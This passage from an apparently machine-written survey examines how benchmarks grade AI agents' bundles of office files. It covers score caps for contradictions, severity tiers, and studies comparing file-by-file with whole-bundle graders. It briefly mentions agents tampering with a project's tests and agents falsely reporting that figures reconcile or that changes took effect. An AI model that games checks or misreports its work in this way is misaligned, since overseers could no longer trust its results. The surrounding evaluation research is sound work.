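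### The case against gates

The most serious objection is the harm false alarms do. The table uses the earlier example of a bundle with 40 pairs of figures, but with every pair actually matching. It assumes that misreadings are independent and always look like contradictions. It compares a gate that any mismatch triggers with an average in which each pair has a weight of 5 out of 600.

| Figures read correctly | Sound bundles that the gate would cap | Average loss without the gate |
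|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 3.3 points |
| 99% | 55% | 0.7 points |
| 99.9% | 8% | 0.1 points |

A grader that reads 99% of figures correctly would therefore cap more than half of all sound bundles, while the average would hardly change. Misreading is only one source of error. Dücker and colleagues report that every automated grader they tested had difficulty reconciling linked data across parts of an agent's work. AutoRubric, which is given the log of the agent's actions but not the finished files, gave the wrong verdict on 20% of the criteria that required this in one of their two test sets.

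GAUGE's gate for sources went wrong in just this way. The first version also required every number in the memo to appear in the assumptions file, and it fired on 77% of runs. Many of the numbers it flagged were approximations or results the agent had calculated from other figures, not assumptions. Lu and colleagues narrowed the gate to check only that cited cells exist, rescored every run, and left the match between memo and workbook as an ordinary facet. (The published rubric for the source facet still has the old wording.) This is a good reason to be cautious about a memo gate, but the problem was the rule's scope, and a gate that compared only the share price in the two files would have avoided it.

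Gates can also penalise competent professionals. Lu and colleagues intended twelve professional brokers' models never to trigger a gate, but some did. The brokers' files contained broken links to data terminals, legitimately typed-in assumptions, and layouts the code couldn't follow. The researchers kept the caps and decided to validate the code only on models with the layout GAUGE requires. In the later test with people, senior analysts scored far higher overall than Claude Fable 5 but triggered gates more often, on 17% of attempts.

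Another objection is that a gate for any contradiction can heavily penalize good work for a trivial mismatch. If the memo gives a tax rate of 25% and the workbook uses 24.9%, the gate would cut a score of 99 to 60. The agent would get the same score if the memo recommended buying a company that the workbook valued at half the price.

The last objection is that gates remove partial credit. In the first table, the invented bundle and the weak one both score 60, although their averages are 32 points apart. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, four of the models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so pass/fail grading would have made them almost indistinguishable. But partial credit alone would let a program score well without an essential property, so the benchmark caps the score, for example at 0.60 out of 1, if an essential criterion fails. It reserves zero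 for violations that a project's maintainers would never accept, such as tampering with the project's tests.

In DeliverBench, a "fatal" gate sets the score for a whole project to zero. This is presumably why Kimi K3 received zero for the final files of a refinancing project, even though its intermediate work had the third-highest average of the seven systems. The other six scored between 28 and 42 on the final files. Any score above about 11 would have moved Kimi from fourth to third place in the overall ranking across 11 projects. Liu and colleagues don't say which defect caused the zero, so readers can't judge whether it was deserved.

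### Materiality thresholds

Many of these objections apply to gates that fire on any mismatch, but a gate can be narrower. It could use the auditors' test of *materiality* and cap the score only for errors that could influence a reader's decisions. GAUGE's tolerances of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% are a crude version of this test. They prevent gates from firing on tiny differences but don't depend on what the reader is deciding.

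A better test is whether the contradiction changes the decision. Suppose the invented company's whole value comes from a cash flow that grows by 2.5% a year forever. The workbook's 9.5% discount rate gives a value of $1,000 million, and the memo's 10% gives $933 million. If the owners have an offer of $960 million, they should reject it at 9.5% but accept it at 10%, so the contradiction is material. If the offer is $1,200 million, they should accept it at either rate. The contradiction is still a defect, but capping the score at 60 would be hard to justify.

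The size of a mismatch is therefore a poor guide on its own. A gap of half a percentage point in the discount rate can matter more than one of 10% in a minor cost. The grader can estimate the effect with the recalculation test described earlier. It also needs a description of the decision, which the task's author can provide in advance. Some contradictions are material without changing any calculation. For example, a contradictory statement that margins are falling could put off a buyer even if the valuation is right.

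### Severity tiers

Materiality can be a matter of degree. FrontierFinance (Krumdick et al.) first screens out unusable financial models, such as those that take data from the wrong year or contain no formulas. It then scores the rest on graded levels, deducting more for errors that would take a person more work to correct.

Effort is a reasonable measure for a badly built model but a misleading one for contradictions. Changing "10%" to "9.5%" in a memo takes seconds once someone has noticed it. The harm comes from nobody noticing, so a cross-file check should grade contradictions by what a reader might do as a result. A possible scheme for the invented bundle is:

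| Tier | Test | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | No sensible reader would act differently | Ordinary weight in the average | A tax rate of 25% in the memo and 24.9% in the workbook |
| Major | A reader would be misled about something important, but the recommendation stands | Cap of 79 | "Margins are falling" when the workbook shows them rising |
| Critical | The recommendation depends on which file is right | Cap of 50 | Two discount rates when the offer is $960 million |

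The caps are judgment calls, as are GAUGE's, which began as first drafts. One way to choose a cap is to set it just below a threshold that matters for how the score is used. On BankerToolBench's scale, work that scores 80 or above needs at most light edits, so a cap of 79 would keep a bundle with a major contradiction out of that group while preserving most differences among weaker bundles. Other benchmarks would need their own thresholds.

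Tiers also help with contradictions that share a cause. In the earlier example, one missed update to a deck led to 15 contradictory pairs of figures across four quantities. If each item counted has a weight of 5 out of 600, the deck loses 12.5 points when the grader counts pairs, 3.3 when it counts quantities and 0.8 when it counts causes. Counting pairs penalises an agent for repeating a figure, which is often what the client wants. Counting causes makes more sense, with the tier set by the most important figure affected. If the grader can't establish the cause, it can count quantities instead. The choice matters less with a cap, because the limit is the same for one critical contradiction as for 15.

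### Human review before a cap applies

A person can check the flagged figures before a gate caps the score. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 bundles contain a critical contradiction, and that the grader flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 bundles correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of the caps would be mistakes if they applied automatically. The reviewer would have to look at 135 bundles instead of 1,000, and could go straight to the two locations the grader recorded. This would remove most of the false alarms but would not recover the ten contradictions the grader missed.

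Doubtful cases need a separate status until someone reviews them. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, passes an agent only if it meets every criterion. If the agent fails none but the judge finds one ambiguous, the run is marked "unresolved" and counts as not passing. This rule is simple but penalizes the agent for the judge's uncertainty. A benchmark with human reviewers could leave the score cap off until they decide.

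Review is practical for a benchmark with a few hundred bundles, but probably not for training, where a grader may have to score many thousands of attempts. For training, a designer could reserve automatic caps for a few headline figures that code can read from fixed locations, and leave everything else in the average. Publishing the score before and after the gates also shows readers how much each cap took away. In DeliverBench, Liu and colleagues similarly report a separate cross-file consistency score, calculated before any fatal gate applies.

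## How often does file-by-file grading miss contradictions?

Nobody appears to have measured how often file-by-file grading misses contradictions in bundles of office files. To measure this directly, researchers could plant contradictions in a set of bundles, grade each bundle once file by file and once as a whole, and compare how many each method finds. Simple arithmetic and several studies of similar problems suggest that file-by-file grading misses most contradictions between files, but none of this evidence gives a reliable rate.

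### What one file can reveal

In the invented bundle, the memo gives a discount rate of 10% and the workbook gives 9.5%. A grader who opens only the memo sees a normal rate for a software company, and nothing else in the memo conflicts with it. A grader who opens only the workbook never sees the 10%. Both can do their job perfectly and still pass the bundle, so more skilled graders would not help.

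The same is true of claims in words. In one DeliverBench project, Liu and colleagues found a closing memo that recorded that some calibration data had arrived, and a task register that still listed the missing data as the current obstacle. Each entry is ordinary on its own. A client who relied on the register would have gone looking for data that had already arrived.

A file-by-file grader can catch a contradiction indirectly if an answer key covers the incorrect figure. Suppose the files in a bundle share 60 figures and the keys cover 12 of them. If a contradiction is equally likely to affect any of the 60, the graders miss at least 80% of contradictions, because the keys don't cover the other 48 figures.

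Coverage reaches 20% only if graders check each of the 12 keyed figures in every file that repeats it. If three files each contain all 60 figures, a wrong number could appear in 180 places. A rubric that checks the 12 figures only in the workbook covers 12 of those places, or 7%. It would miss a wrong revenue figure in the deck even if it checks revenue in the workbook.

Tolerances reduce the share further. For example, if the answer key is $398 million with a 5% tolerance, a deck that still shows the outdated forecast of $412 million would pass that check.

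Real contradictions are not spread evenly, so the share that keys catch could be higher or lower than 20%. Keys tend to cover headline figures, which files repeat most often, so they might catch more. But forecasts and valuations often have no fair key, and an agent may revise them several times while building the files. If most contradictions involve these figures, the keys will catch very few.

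Graders can also get indirect evidence by comparing a file with the client's own documents, as in DuMateBench, where Niu and colleagues give each output file its own rubric. Or they may notice an implausible figure, such as yearly revenue of $0.41 million for a company with 900 employees. Neither check helps with the discount rate, because the analyst chose it and both versions are plausible.

### The closest result from office work

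In one DeliverBench project, an audit of a company's IT controls, reviewers send comments and the agent has to revise its files. All seven systems that Liu and colleagues tested met the four criteria that directly addressed the reviewers' comments. Only four systems passed a check on whether the changes had reached the other affected documents, and only one passed a check on whether the files could be traced to one another. A grader who used only the four direct criteria would have given all seven systems full marks. This is a single project, though, and a broken trail between files isn't always a contradiction.

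DeliverBench also scores agents' work twice, after each subtask and again as a final package. Every system scored lower on the final package, by between 11.3 and 18.5 points. The final assessment uses different criteria and later versions of the files, so this gap doesn't measure how much piecemeal grading misses. Much of the gap must have causes other than contradictions between files, because cross-file consistency was not the weakest part of the packages. The systems' average scores for it ranged from 51 to 73, compared with 38 to 66 for the quality of individual files.

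### Five readers with separate parts

The closest controlled experiment used long documents instead of bundles of files. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) compared how well AI models find contradictions between distant sections when one copy reads the whole document and when five copies each read a part.

The four documents were a fund prospectus, a software licence and joint development agreement, a technical specification for a clinical platform, and another for a cloud service. Fukui planted four contradictions in each, sixteen in total. Each contradiction was between two sections that were not wrong on their own. In the licence agreement, for example, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another gives a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination.

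In the single-reader condition, one model reviewed the whole document. In the split condition, five workers each reviewed a fixed set of sections, and a final step combined their reviews into one report. With an eight-section document, one worker would review sections 1 and 2 and another only section 5.

Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each report with an answer key and gave credit for a contradiction only if the report identified the conflict between the two sections. Each model's miss rate is based on 40 reviews, ten of each document, which gave it 160 chances to find a contradiction. Fukui measured false alarms with 24 reviews per model of versions without the planted contradictions.

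| Model | Missed by one reader | Missed by five readers | False alarms with five readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.4% | 97.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8% | 94.4% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.5% | 86.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning | 23.1% | 73.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| Grok-4 | 21.2% | 100% | 0% |
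| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% | 100% | 0% |

For nine of the ten models, the share of contradictions missed rose from 21–38% when one reader had the whole document to 74–100% when it was split among five. (Fukui counts Opus 4.7 with and without extended reasoning as two models.) The tenth, Llama 3.3, missed almost everything even with the whole document, so its result is of little use for judging the effect of splitting. Extended reasoning helped Opus 4.7 somewhat, but it still missed more than three times as many contradictions with five readers as with one. In 16 of its 40 combined reports, it missed all four contradictions.

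The false-alarm rates look low partly because of how Fukui counts them. Each clean document has four possible false alarms, one for each contradiction that Fukui left out. Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning raised only 9.4% of these, but 6 of 24 reviews contained at least one. A gate that capped the score after any reported contradiction would have penalised all six. The judge worked from a list of specific conflicts, so the scoring may also have missed alarms about other pairs of sections.

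Newer Claude models mostly missed fewer contradictions and raised more false alarms. Fukui interprets this mainly as a greater tendency to report problems, with no steady improvement in telling flawed documents from clean ones. GPT-5 found 2 of the 160 planted contradictions and raised 3 false alarms in 96 chances, so its reports didn't help distinguish flawed documents from clean ones.

Fukui gives false-alarm rates only for the split condition, so the published figures can't rule out that the single readers found more contradictions partly because they were more willing to report them.

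### Problems with the experiment

The workers' instructions mistakenly named the sections of a generic technical specification, left over from an earlier study, which did not match the four documents. Fukui discovered this before submitting the paper, registered how to interpret the result of a smaller test, and then ran that test with corrected instructions.

The re-run used Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning on the prospectus and the clinical specification. Fukui assigned the two sections involved in each contradiction to different workers. One reader found 70 of 80 contradictions, and five readers found 12 of 80. The mistake therefore doesn't explain the drop, at least for this model and these documents.

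The five readers had a higher detection rate on the clinical specification (25%) than on the prospectus (5%). Fukui suggests that some workers may have received both sections of a contradiction, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that all eight were split. If some were not split, the true detection rate for split contradictions could be lower than 15%.

The workers' limited view may not have been the only cause of the misses. Fukui writes that no worker knew about the others, but the quoted transcripts show agents discussing one another and an absent colleague called Emma. In one run, an agent compared five sections of the licence agreement in its private notes and concluded that they all favoured the same party, yet the final report identified none of the four contradictions. Information from several sections had evidently reached that agent, so part of the failure lay in what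 the agents chose to report. However, the agent could have recognised that the agreement was one-sided without noticing that any of its clauses conflicted, and the quoted notes don't show that it noticed a conflict.

The judge read only the first 8,000 characters of each report. If the combined reports were longer than those by single readers, this limit would have exaggerated the difference. The study also has only one author, and newer models have since overtaken all ten. A stronger model would probably find more contradictions when reading the whole document. Its extra ability would help less if it were one of five readers, each given part of the document, because it can't compare a clause with one it hasn't seen.

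Finally, grading separate files differs from reviewing sections of one document. Sections of a contract often refer to each other, so a worker may realise that something relevant is missing, whereas a memo usually reads as complete. The combining step in Fukui's experiment also received all five reviews, while a benchmark that averages separate file scores has no such step. Both differences could make file-by-file grading miss more contradictions than Fukui's workers did. But file-by-file graders often have answer keys, which Fukui's workers did not, and this could make them miss fewer. It would therefore be a mistake to use 74–100% as the miss rate for office bundles.

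### One file or the whole package

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check AI-written research papers for four kinds of flaw, such as training on test data or reporting only the most favourable results. For each kind, they assembled 200 examples, half of which had the flaw. The judge received either the paper alone or the paper with its code and logs.

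| | Paper alone | Paper, code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 47% | 78% |
| False alarms | 44% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 51% | 74% |

With the paper alone, the judge did about as well as chance. The extra files reduced both misses and false alarms, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more flaws. These results partly make up for the false-alarm rates missing from Fukui, although the task is rather different. Many of the flaws are bad research methods, not contradictions between two statements. The researchers also inserted some flaws by hand and changed the logs to match, which may have made those flaws easier to find than natural ones.

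### Reviewers who had every file

Giving a grader all the files removes the main obstacle in Fukui's experiment, but the grader still has to compare them. A small study of loan applications suggests that people often don't. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. Each reviewer received one applicant's package of 42 to 47 documents, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms.

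The researchers had altered every document and knew that many account and taxpayer numbers no longer matched. They did not tell the reviewers this, but asked them to do an ordinary review and report any problems, including doubts about authenticity. The reviewers marked each file as clear, suspicious or lacking enough information, and explained why.

Ren and colleagues counted a concern as supported only if the reviewer's explanation mentioned something the alterations had caused. For example, they did not count a reviewer's suspicion of a large transfer that also appeared in the genuine statement. Of the 132 judgements, 14 contained a supported concern.

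| Where the numbers conflicted | Judgements | Supported concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 | 6% |
| No conflict found | 31 | 0 | 0% |

The reviewers were about six times as likely to raise a supported concern about a conflict within the file they were judging as about a conflict between files. Of the five concerns about conflicts between files, three involved taxpayer numbers that differed across tax forms. In the other two, the account number on a letter confirming an account balance did not match the one on the accompanying brokerage statement. No reviewer pointed out that account numbers on the payslips conflicted with those on the bank statements.

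The reviewers may not have had time for a thorough comparison. Ren and colleagues paid each reviewer $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, and did not record how long the reviewers spent. A package of 45 files contains 990 pairs, so a reviewer who compared every pair in three hours would have about 11 seconds for each.

The counting method may also make the reviewers look worse at comparing files than they were. Each of the 78 judgements is about one file, but several files can share one conflict. If a reviewer noticed that three tax forms had different taxpayer numbers but mentioned it only on the first, the other two judgements would count as misses.

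The type of document could also explain some of the difference. Many of the conflicts within a file were in savings statements, while tax forms and payroll records made up much of the group with conflicts only between files. Reviewers may read savings statements more carefully. The three reviewers each saw a different package, so these explanations can't be separated.

Ren and colleagues altered every file, so the study provides no false-alarm rate for sound packages. A single author decided which concerns were supported, and the study comes from Scam.ai, which develops products for detecting document fraud. The conflicts involved identification numbers, and a reviewer might pay more attention to two different valuations of a company, so the 6% does not estimate how often a professional would notice a contradiction in a financial bundle.

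### From having the files to comparing them

People in the two studies missed the same kind of error for different reasons. Fukui's workers mostly lacked one of the two conflicting statements. Ren and colleagues' reviewers had both but seldom compared them, perhaps partly because they had to fill in a separate judgement for each file. A benchmark could reproduce this problem by giving a judge the whole bundle with a separate rubric for each file, because the judge may never compare files unless a criterion requires it.

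Both problems seem to occur in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), which looked for conflicting rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document about how the company's models should behave. In one conflict, a rule forbids the model from changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, while a rule in another section requires code to run. If a user asks the model only to add comments to a broken program and wants nothing but code in reply, the model can't follow both rules.

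Xie and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 search the document in several ways, and two reviewers checked every conflict it reported. In some versions, the model also had to describe a situation in which both rules apply and explain why no response could satisfy both.

| What the model read at one time | Had to justify each conflict | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document, in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 |
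| The whole document, as an agent | No | 9 | 0 |
| Rules from one section | Yes | 8 | 1 |
| Related rules from any section | No | 221 | 3 |
| Related rules from any section | Yes | 13 | 5 |

The two versions that required a justification provide the most informative comparison because they differ mainly in how the researchers grouped the rules. Grouping related rules from across the document found five conflicts, while reading by section found only one, between two rules in the same section.

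When the model read the whole document, all 25 conflicts it reported were wrong, often because it had overlooked a nearby exception. This evidence is weaker because the whole-document versions did not require a justification and cost less to run ($5 and $28, compared with $56 for the most successful version). Nobody knows how many conflicts the Model Spec contains, so the study can't provide a miss rate for any method.

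Comparing files also requires matching the right figures. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numerical claims in AI agents' research submissions against the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in those files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed figures. A checker would make the same mistake if it matched the deck's 22% margin to the wrong year in the workbook.

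Graders who each read one file could still catch contradictions if they passed on quantity records as well as a verdict, and a final step compared the records from all the files. In Fukui's experiment, the combining step received only reviews, and a worker who saw nothing wrong with the arbitration clause had little reason to mention it. If each worker had listed every rule about where disputes go, the final step would have had both the Singapore clause and the Tokyo clause. Fukui did not test this arrangement. It would also miss anything the workers left off their lists, and a missing caveat is easier to leave off than a number.

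## How reliable are graders that see every file?

A grader that sees every file can compare a memo's discount rate with the workbook's, but it may fail to do so, or it may report a conflict that isn't there. Measuring its reliability would take two numbers, *recall* (the share of real contradictions it finds) and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of sound files or figures it flags). Benchmarks more often report how well the grader agrees with experts across all criteria, which is a weaker test of cross-file checking.

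### Agreement with experts

Lau and colleagues found that Gandalf, the agentic judge in BankerToolBench, agreed with human bankers' verdicts on 88.2% of criteria, while the bankers agreed with one another on 84.6%.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Two graders who each marked a random half of the criteria as met would agree about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

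Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gandalf's kappa was 0.76. With observed agreement of 88.2%, that implies a chance agreement of about 51%, since (0.882 − 0.508) ÷ (1 − 0.508) = 0.76. Kappa between bankers ranged from 0.69 to 0.82.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when contradictions are rare. If 5% of the pairs of figures in a set of bundles conflict, a judge that never reports a contradiction will agree with a perfect expert on 95% of pairs, but its kappa will be 0.

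Gandalf's higher percentage doesn't show that it is more reliable than a banker. Two bankers who were each right on 91.6% of criteria and made mistakes independently would agree on only 84.6% of them (0.916² + 0.084²). Gandalf's results had a standard deviation of only 0.4% between runs, but a judge that missed the same contradiction every time would be just as consistent.

An overall accuracy figure can also hide a weakness in one category. Only about a tenth of the criteria in this comparison concern Internal Consistency. If Gandalf were right on 60% of those and 91.3% of the rest, its overall accuracy would still be 88.2%. The most relevant evidence is the earlier result from Dücker and colleagues, in which Gandalf erred on about 15% of the criteria that require tracing a value. So Gandalf is probably less accurate on consistency than it is overall, but far more accurate than the 60% in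 this example.

For EvoCowork, Liu and colleagues had three people score 60 outputs of each kind. They agreed almost perfectly on the cross-office bundles, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.983 (1 is perfect agreement). The automated scores differed from the human consensus by an average of 7.4 points out of 100. That difference is large for tasks where the best configuration averaged 30.6, and many single contradictions would lower a score by less than 7.4 points.

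More than half of the programs that graded spreadsheets failed to give an empty submission the expected score of zero, yet their scores were the closest to the human ones, with an average difference of 3.8 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that testing the code and comparing its scores with people's measure different things. People and a program applying the same rubric will also agree if both ignore a contradiction that the rubric doesn't mention.

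Liu and colleagues also had reviewers check the categories assigned to 160 recorded failures, and the reviewers found no mistakes. This only partly supports the low count of cross-file contradictions, because checking recorded failures cannot reveal contradictions that nobody recorded.

When Lu and colleagues replaced GAUGE's model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the ranking of the agents barely changed. But code determines 54% of the benchmark's facet outcomes, including whether the memo matches the workbook, so the swap could not affect a large part of every score. Two model judges may also miss the same errors.

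### Tests with planted errors

Researchers who plant errors in a document know what a grader should find. In the two studies below, researchers planted errors in single documents, which is easier than planting them in bundles, and mostly tested older models. The detection rates are a poor guide to how well the best current models would do, but the studies clearly show how graders fail.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu et al., 2026) tested models on 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, containing 4,123 errors of 15 types. Two of these types correspond closely to contradictions. A *numerical inconsistency* is a figure that differs between sections, such as a tax rate given as 6% in one place and 8% in another. A *conflicting expression* is a pair of statements that can't both be true, such as one saying a project is ineligible for bidding and another saying it is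 open for public bidding.

The table shows each model's recall and its *precision*, the share of its reports that were correct.

| Model | Numerical inconsistency: recall | Precision | Conflicting expression: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 9% | 68% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 18% | 21% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 12% | 16% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 8% | 1% | 50% |

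GPT-4o found most of the planted errors but made more than ten reports of numerical inconsistency for each correct one. Some of the incorrect reports were not false alarms in the usual sense, because a report counted as correct only if the model quoted the right sentence and chose the right error type. A real discrepancy with the wrong label therefore counted as a mistake. GPT-4o's recall may also be inflated, because He and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the errors and to screen them before experts checked them.

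He and colleagues tested GPT-5, the newest model in their study, only on a small English set of 56 documents with 198 errors. It found 50% of the errors, and 57% of its reports were correct. These figures cover all error types, and the study gives no separate figures for contradictions.

People missed many errors too. Two second-year finance students reviewed a sample of 100 documents and found 44% of the errors that required financial reasoning, a group that includes both kinds of contradiction. GPT-4o found 57%, but only 28% of the errors it reported were real, compared with 85% of those the students reported. Students are not professionals, but the result suggests that people are better at confirming contradictions than at finding them.

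In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues at American Express tested several ways of prompting LLMs on shorter documents of about 38 sentences. Of these, 449 had one planted contradiction and 442 had none, so the false-alarm rate could be measured directly.

| Method | GPT-4o: recall | False alarms | Llama 3.2 90B: recall | False alarms |
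|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 76% | 40% | 62% | 25% |
| Ask several times and take the majority answer | 79% | 30% | 61% | 34% |
| Ask the model to review its own answer | 67% | 14% | 27% | 12% |

Self-review helped GPT-4o, cutting its false alarms by 26 points while lowering its recall by 9. It made Llama nearly useless, because the model withdrew more than half of its correct answers. Since the effect can vary this much between models, anyone who changes a grader's model has to test the grader again.

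GPT-4o often gave the right answer without identifying the contradiction. Asked once, it correctly flagged 76% of the documents that contradicted themselves, but it quoted the planted sentence in only 70% of those cases, or 54% of all the contradictory documents. A rubric that scores only the verdict on whether a bundle is consistent would give the judge full credit for all 76%.

### Why a judge with every file still misses contradictions

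Length is one reason graders that see every file can be unreliable. He et al. report that F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 40% to 17% as the typical document grew from about 2,500 words to 50,200. The longest documents were also of different kinds, such as company bylaws, so length may not explain the whole drop. Most of the models did worst on errors in the middle of a document. Bundles can be very long. The professional workbooks behind GAUGE have 2,000 to 35,000 cells each, and a bundle may also include a deck and a memo. Even in Fukui's much shorter test documents, a single capable reader with the full text missed 21–38% of the planted contradictions.

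A judge with tools doesn't have to read everything at once, but it may look in too few places. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called Sauron whose spreadsheet preview shows 15 rows and 12 columns of the first sheet unless the judge selects another sheet. If the first sheet is a summary and the discount rate is on the fourth, a judge that stops at the preview misses the rate, and the summary may show no errors.

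Judges also *trust the agent's own account*, such as a closing message that "All figures in the deck and memo tie to the model." Sanayei and colleagues tested several judges on cases where an agent's claims didn't match the data it had left behind. Gandalf received the full log of the agent's actions for this test, but it flagged the sound cases more often than the faulty ones, by 27 percentage points, so access to both the claims and the data was evidently not enough.

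Judges also stop after finding one contradiction. Tan and colleagues joined pairs of documents so that each combined document had two planted contradictions. GPT-4o flagged 88% of the combined documents but never quoted both planted sentences. It quoted about two sentences per document, roughly the number needed to show one contradiction.

The researchers then deleted whatever the model had quoted and asked again, repeating this until it found nothing more. GPT-4o quoted both planted sentences in 35% of the documents, but it quoted almost eight sentences per document, most of them harmless. When the researchers had the model filter its own list, the 35% fell to 5%. Repeated searching is therefore useful for a grader, but something other than the same model has to filter the results.

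Finally, *the rubric may not list the pair*, and broad criteria only partly make up for this. In one test, Sanayei and colleagues asked judges whether there was an error of a given kind anywhere in an agent's log. On 117 logs from general assistant tasks, Sauron located 73% of the marked errors, but it got both the location and the kind right for only 44%. It did far better in another test with specific criteria, although that test used different material.

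He and colleagues found a similar trade-off. When they asked about one type of error at a time instead of all 15 together, average recall over five model settings rose from 28% to 37%, but precision fell from 37% to 16%. A judge told to look for conflicting numbers will find more real conflicts but also report many that don't exist.

### Requiring evidence for every verdict

Sanayei and colleagues designed Sauron to address several of these problems. It works in stages:

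1. A small model groups the criteria that are likely to need the same evidence, such as all those about the discount rate.
2. For each group, an investigator searches the files and the agent's log with queries that return only a limited amount of text.
3. The investigator submits each finding as a claim with an exact source, such as a cell, a passage or the output of a program it has run.
4. A separate verifier retrieves that source and checks whether it supports the claim. Code compares simple values. For anything that needs interpretation, a model sees only the claim and the source, without the investigator's reasoning.
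5. The investigator proposes a verdict, and Sauron accepts it only if verified claims support it.

Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists the evidence. If the investigator runs out of time or budget, the criterion counts as unmet, with a note that evidence was missing.

The instructions are unusually strict about spreadsheets. The investigator must verify calculated values by running code, print the decisive numbers and cite that run. Before accepting that a workbook is free of errors or that its figures reconcile, the investigator must scan every sheet for error cells and check that results agree across sheets. The reason given in the prompt is that a clean main sheet doesn't prove the rest is sound.

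In the invented bundle, the investigator would divide 86.0 by 412.3647, print 20.9%, and cite the run together with the slide that shows 22%. It couldn't mark the margin criterion as met merely because the agent had said the files agreed. For criteria with words such as "all" or "none", Sauron can also check whether the evidence covers every case. If the investigator had compared only the three revenue figures, this check should find that it hadn't established that all the figures match. By default, the check runs only when a group has at least eight criteria.

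Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with other judges on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of its "unmet" verdicts were correct. Gandalf did slightly worse, at 94% and 90% respectively, and cost 30% more to run.

The gap was much larger in a test with planted faults. The researchers made 637 pairs of cases, each with a faulty version and a sound one. The faults included false claims by the agent, missing actions, and changes the agent reported that never took effect.

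| Judge | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with the agent's full log | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with the agent's full log | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% |

The row with the full log is a fairer measure of Gandalf's skill than its 52%, because many of the faults appear only in the log, which Gandalf doesn't normally receive. In that row, Sauron's catch rate is still 23 points higher, and it raises fewer false alarms.

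Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron with one part removed at a time. Its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81 without the log, and to 0.93 without the verification of claims, which also cut the cost by 40%. Most of the benefit in these tests therefore came from access to the log. The researchers did not separately test the instruction to tie out figures across sheets. Sauron's developers, most of them at Scale AI, ran all the tests, and none of the tests used bundles of office files. We can therefore only guess how much the method would help with a workbook, a deck and a memo, though I expect the rule about scanning every sheet to matter more there than it did in these tests.

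A receipt proves that a program printed 20.9%, but not that the program read the right cell or recalculated the workbook first. Receipts do make disagreements easier to diagnose. Sauron's verdicts differed from the human verdicts on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed, and Sauron usually applied the stricter reading. Clearer criteria would have prevented more of them than a better search would have.

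### Seventeen bank decks and eight judges

*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) describes the development of a system that writes presentations for corporate and investment banks. The system produced seventeen deliverables, including credit reviews, financing pitches and an assessment of an offer price, all based on public information about real companies. Over eight rounds, a model judge graded the decks and listed their defects, and coding agents then changed the system to fix them.

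The system tries to prevent contradictions before any judge sees the deck. It keeps a registry of facts, each with a value, unit and period. Where the text needs a number, the writer inserts a key, which the software replaces with the registered value. The software rejects any digit that didn't come from a key. A *narrative-consistency gate* then checks claims made in words. In an invented example, net debt rises from 2.53 to 2.99 times EBITDA in the registry, and the gate rejects a slide title about a falling ratio.

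An earlier design applied the same idea to several files. It used one reconciliation file to draft separate documents for the executive committee, the risk committee and the client, and a script compared every cited number with that file. If a check failed, the system corrected the step that caused the error and regenerated all the documents. This guards well against stale versions, but a wrong value in the reconciliation file would appear in every document.

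Gibert and colleagues measured scores, not how many contradictions the gate caught. They had eight judges from six model families grade the decks from the first and seventh rounds. All eight scored the seventh-round decks higher, but the gain ranged from 5.6 points out of 100 with Claude Haiku to 13.9 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every judge graded the same decks, so the choice of judge alone could more than double the measured gain.

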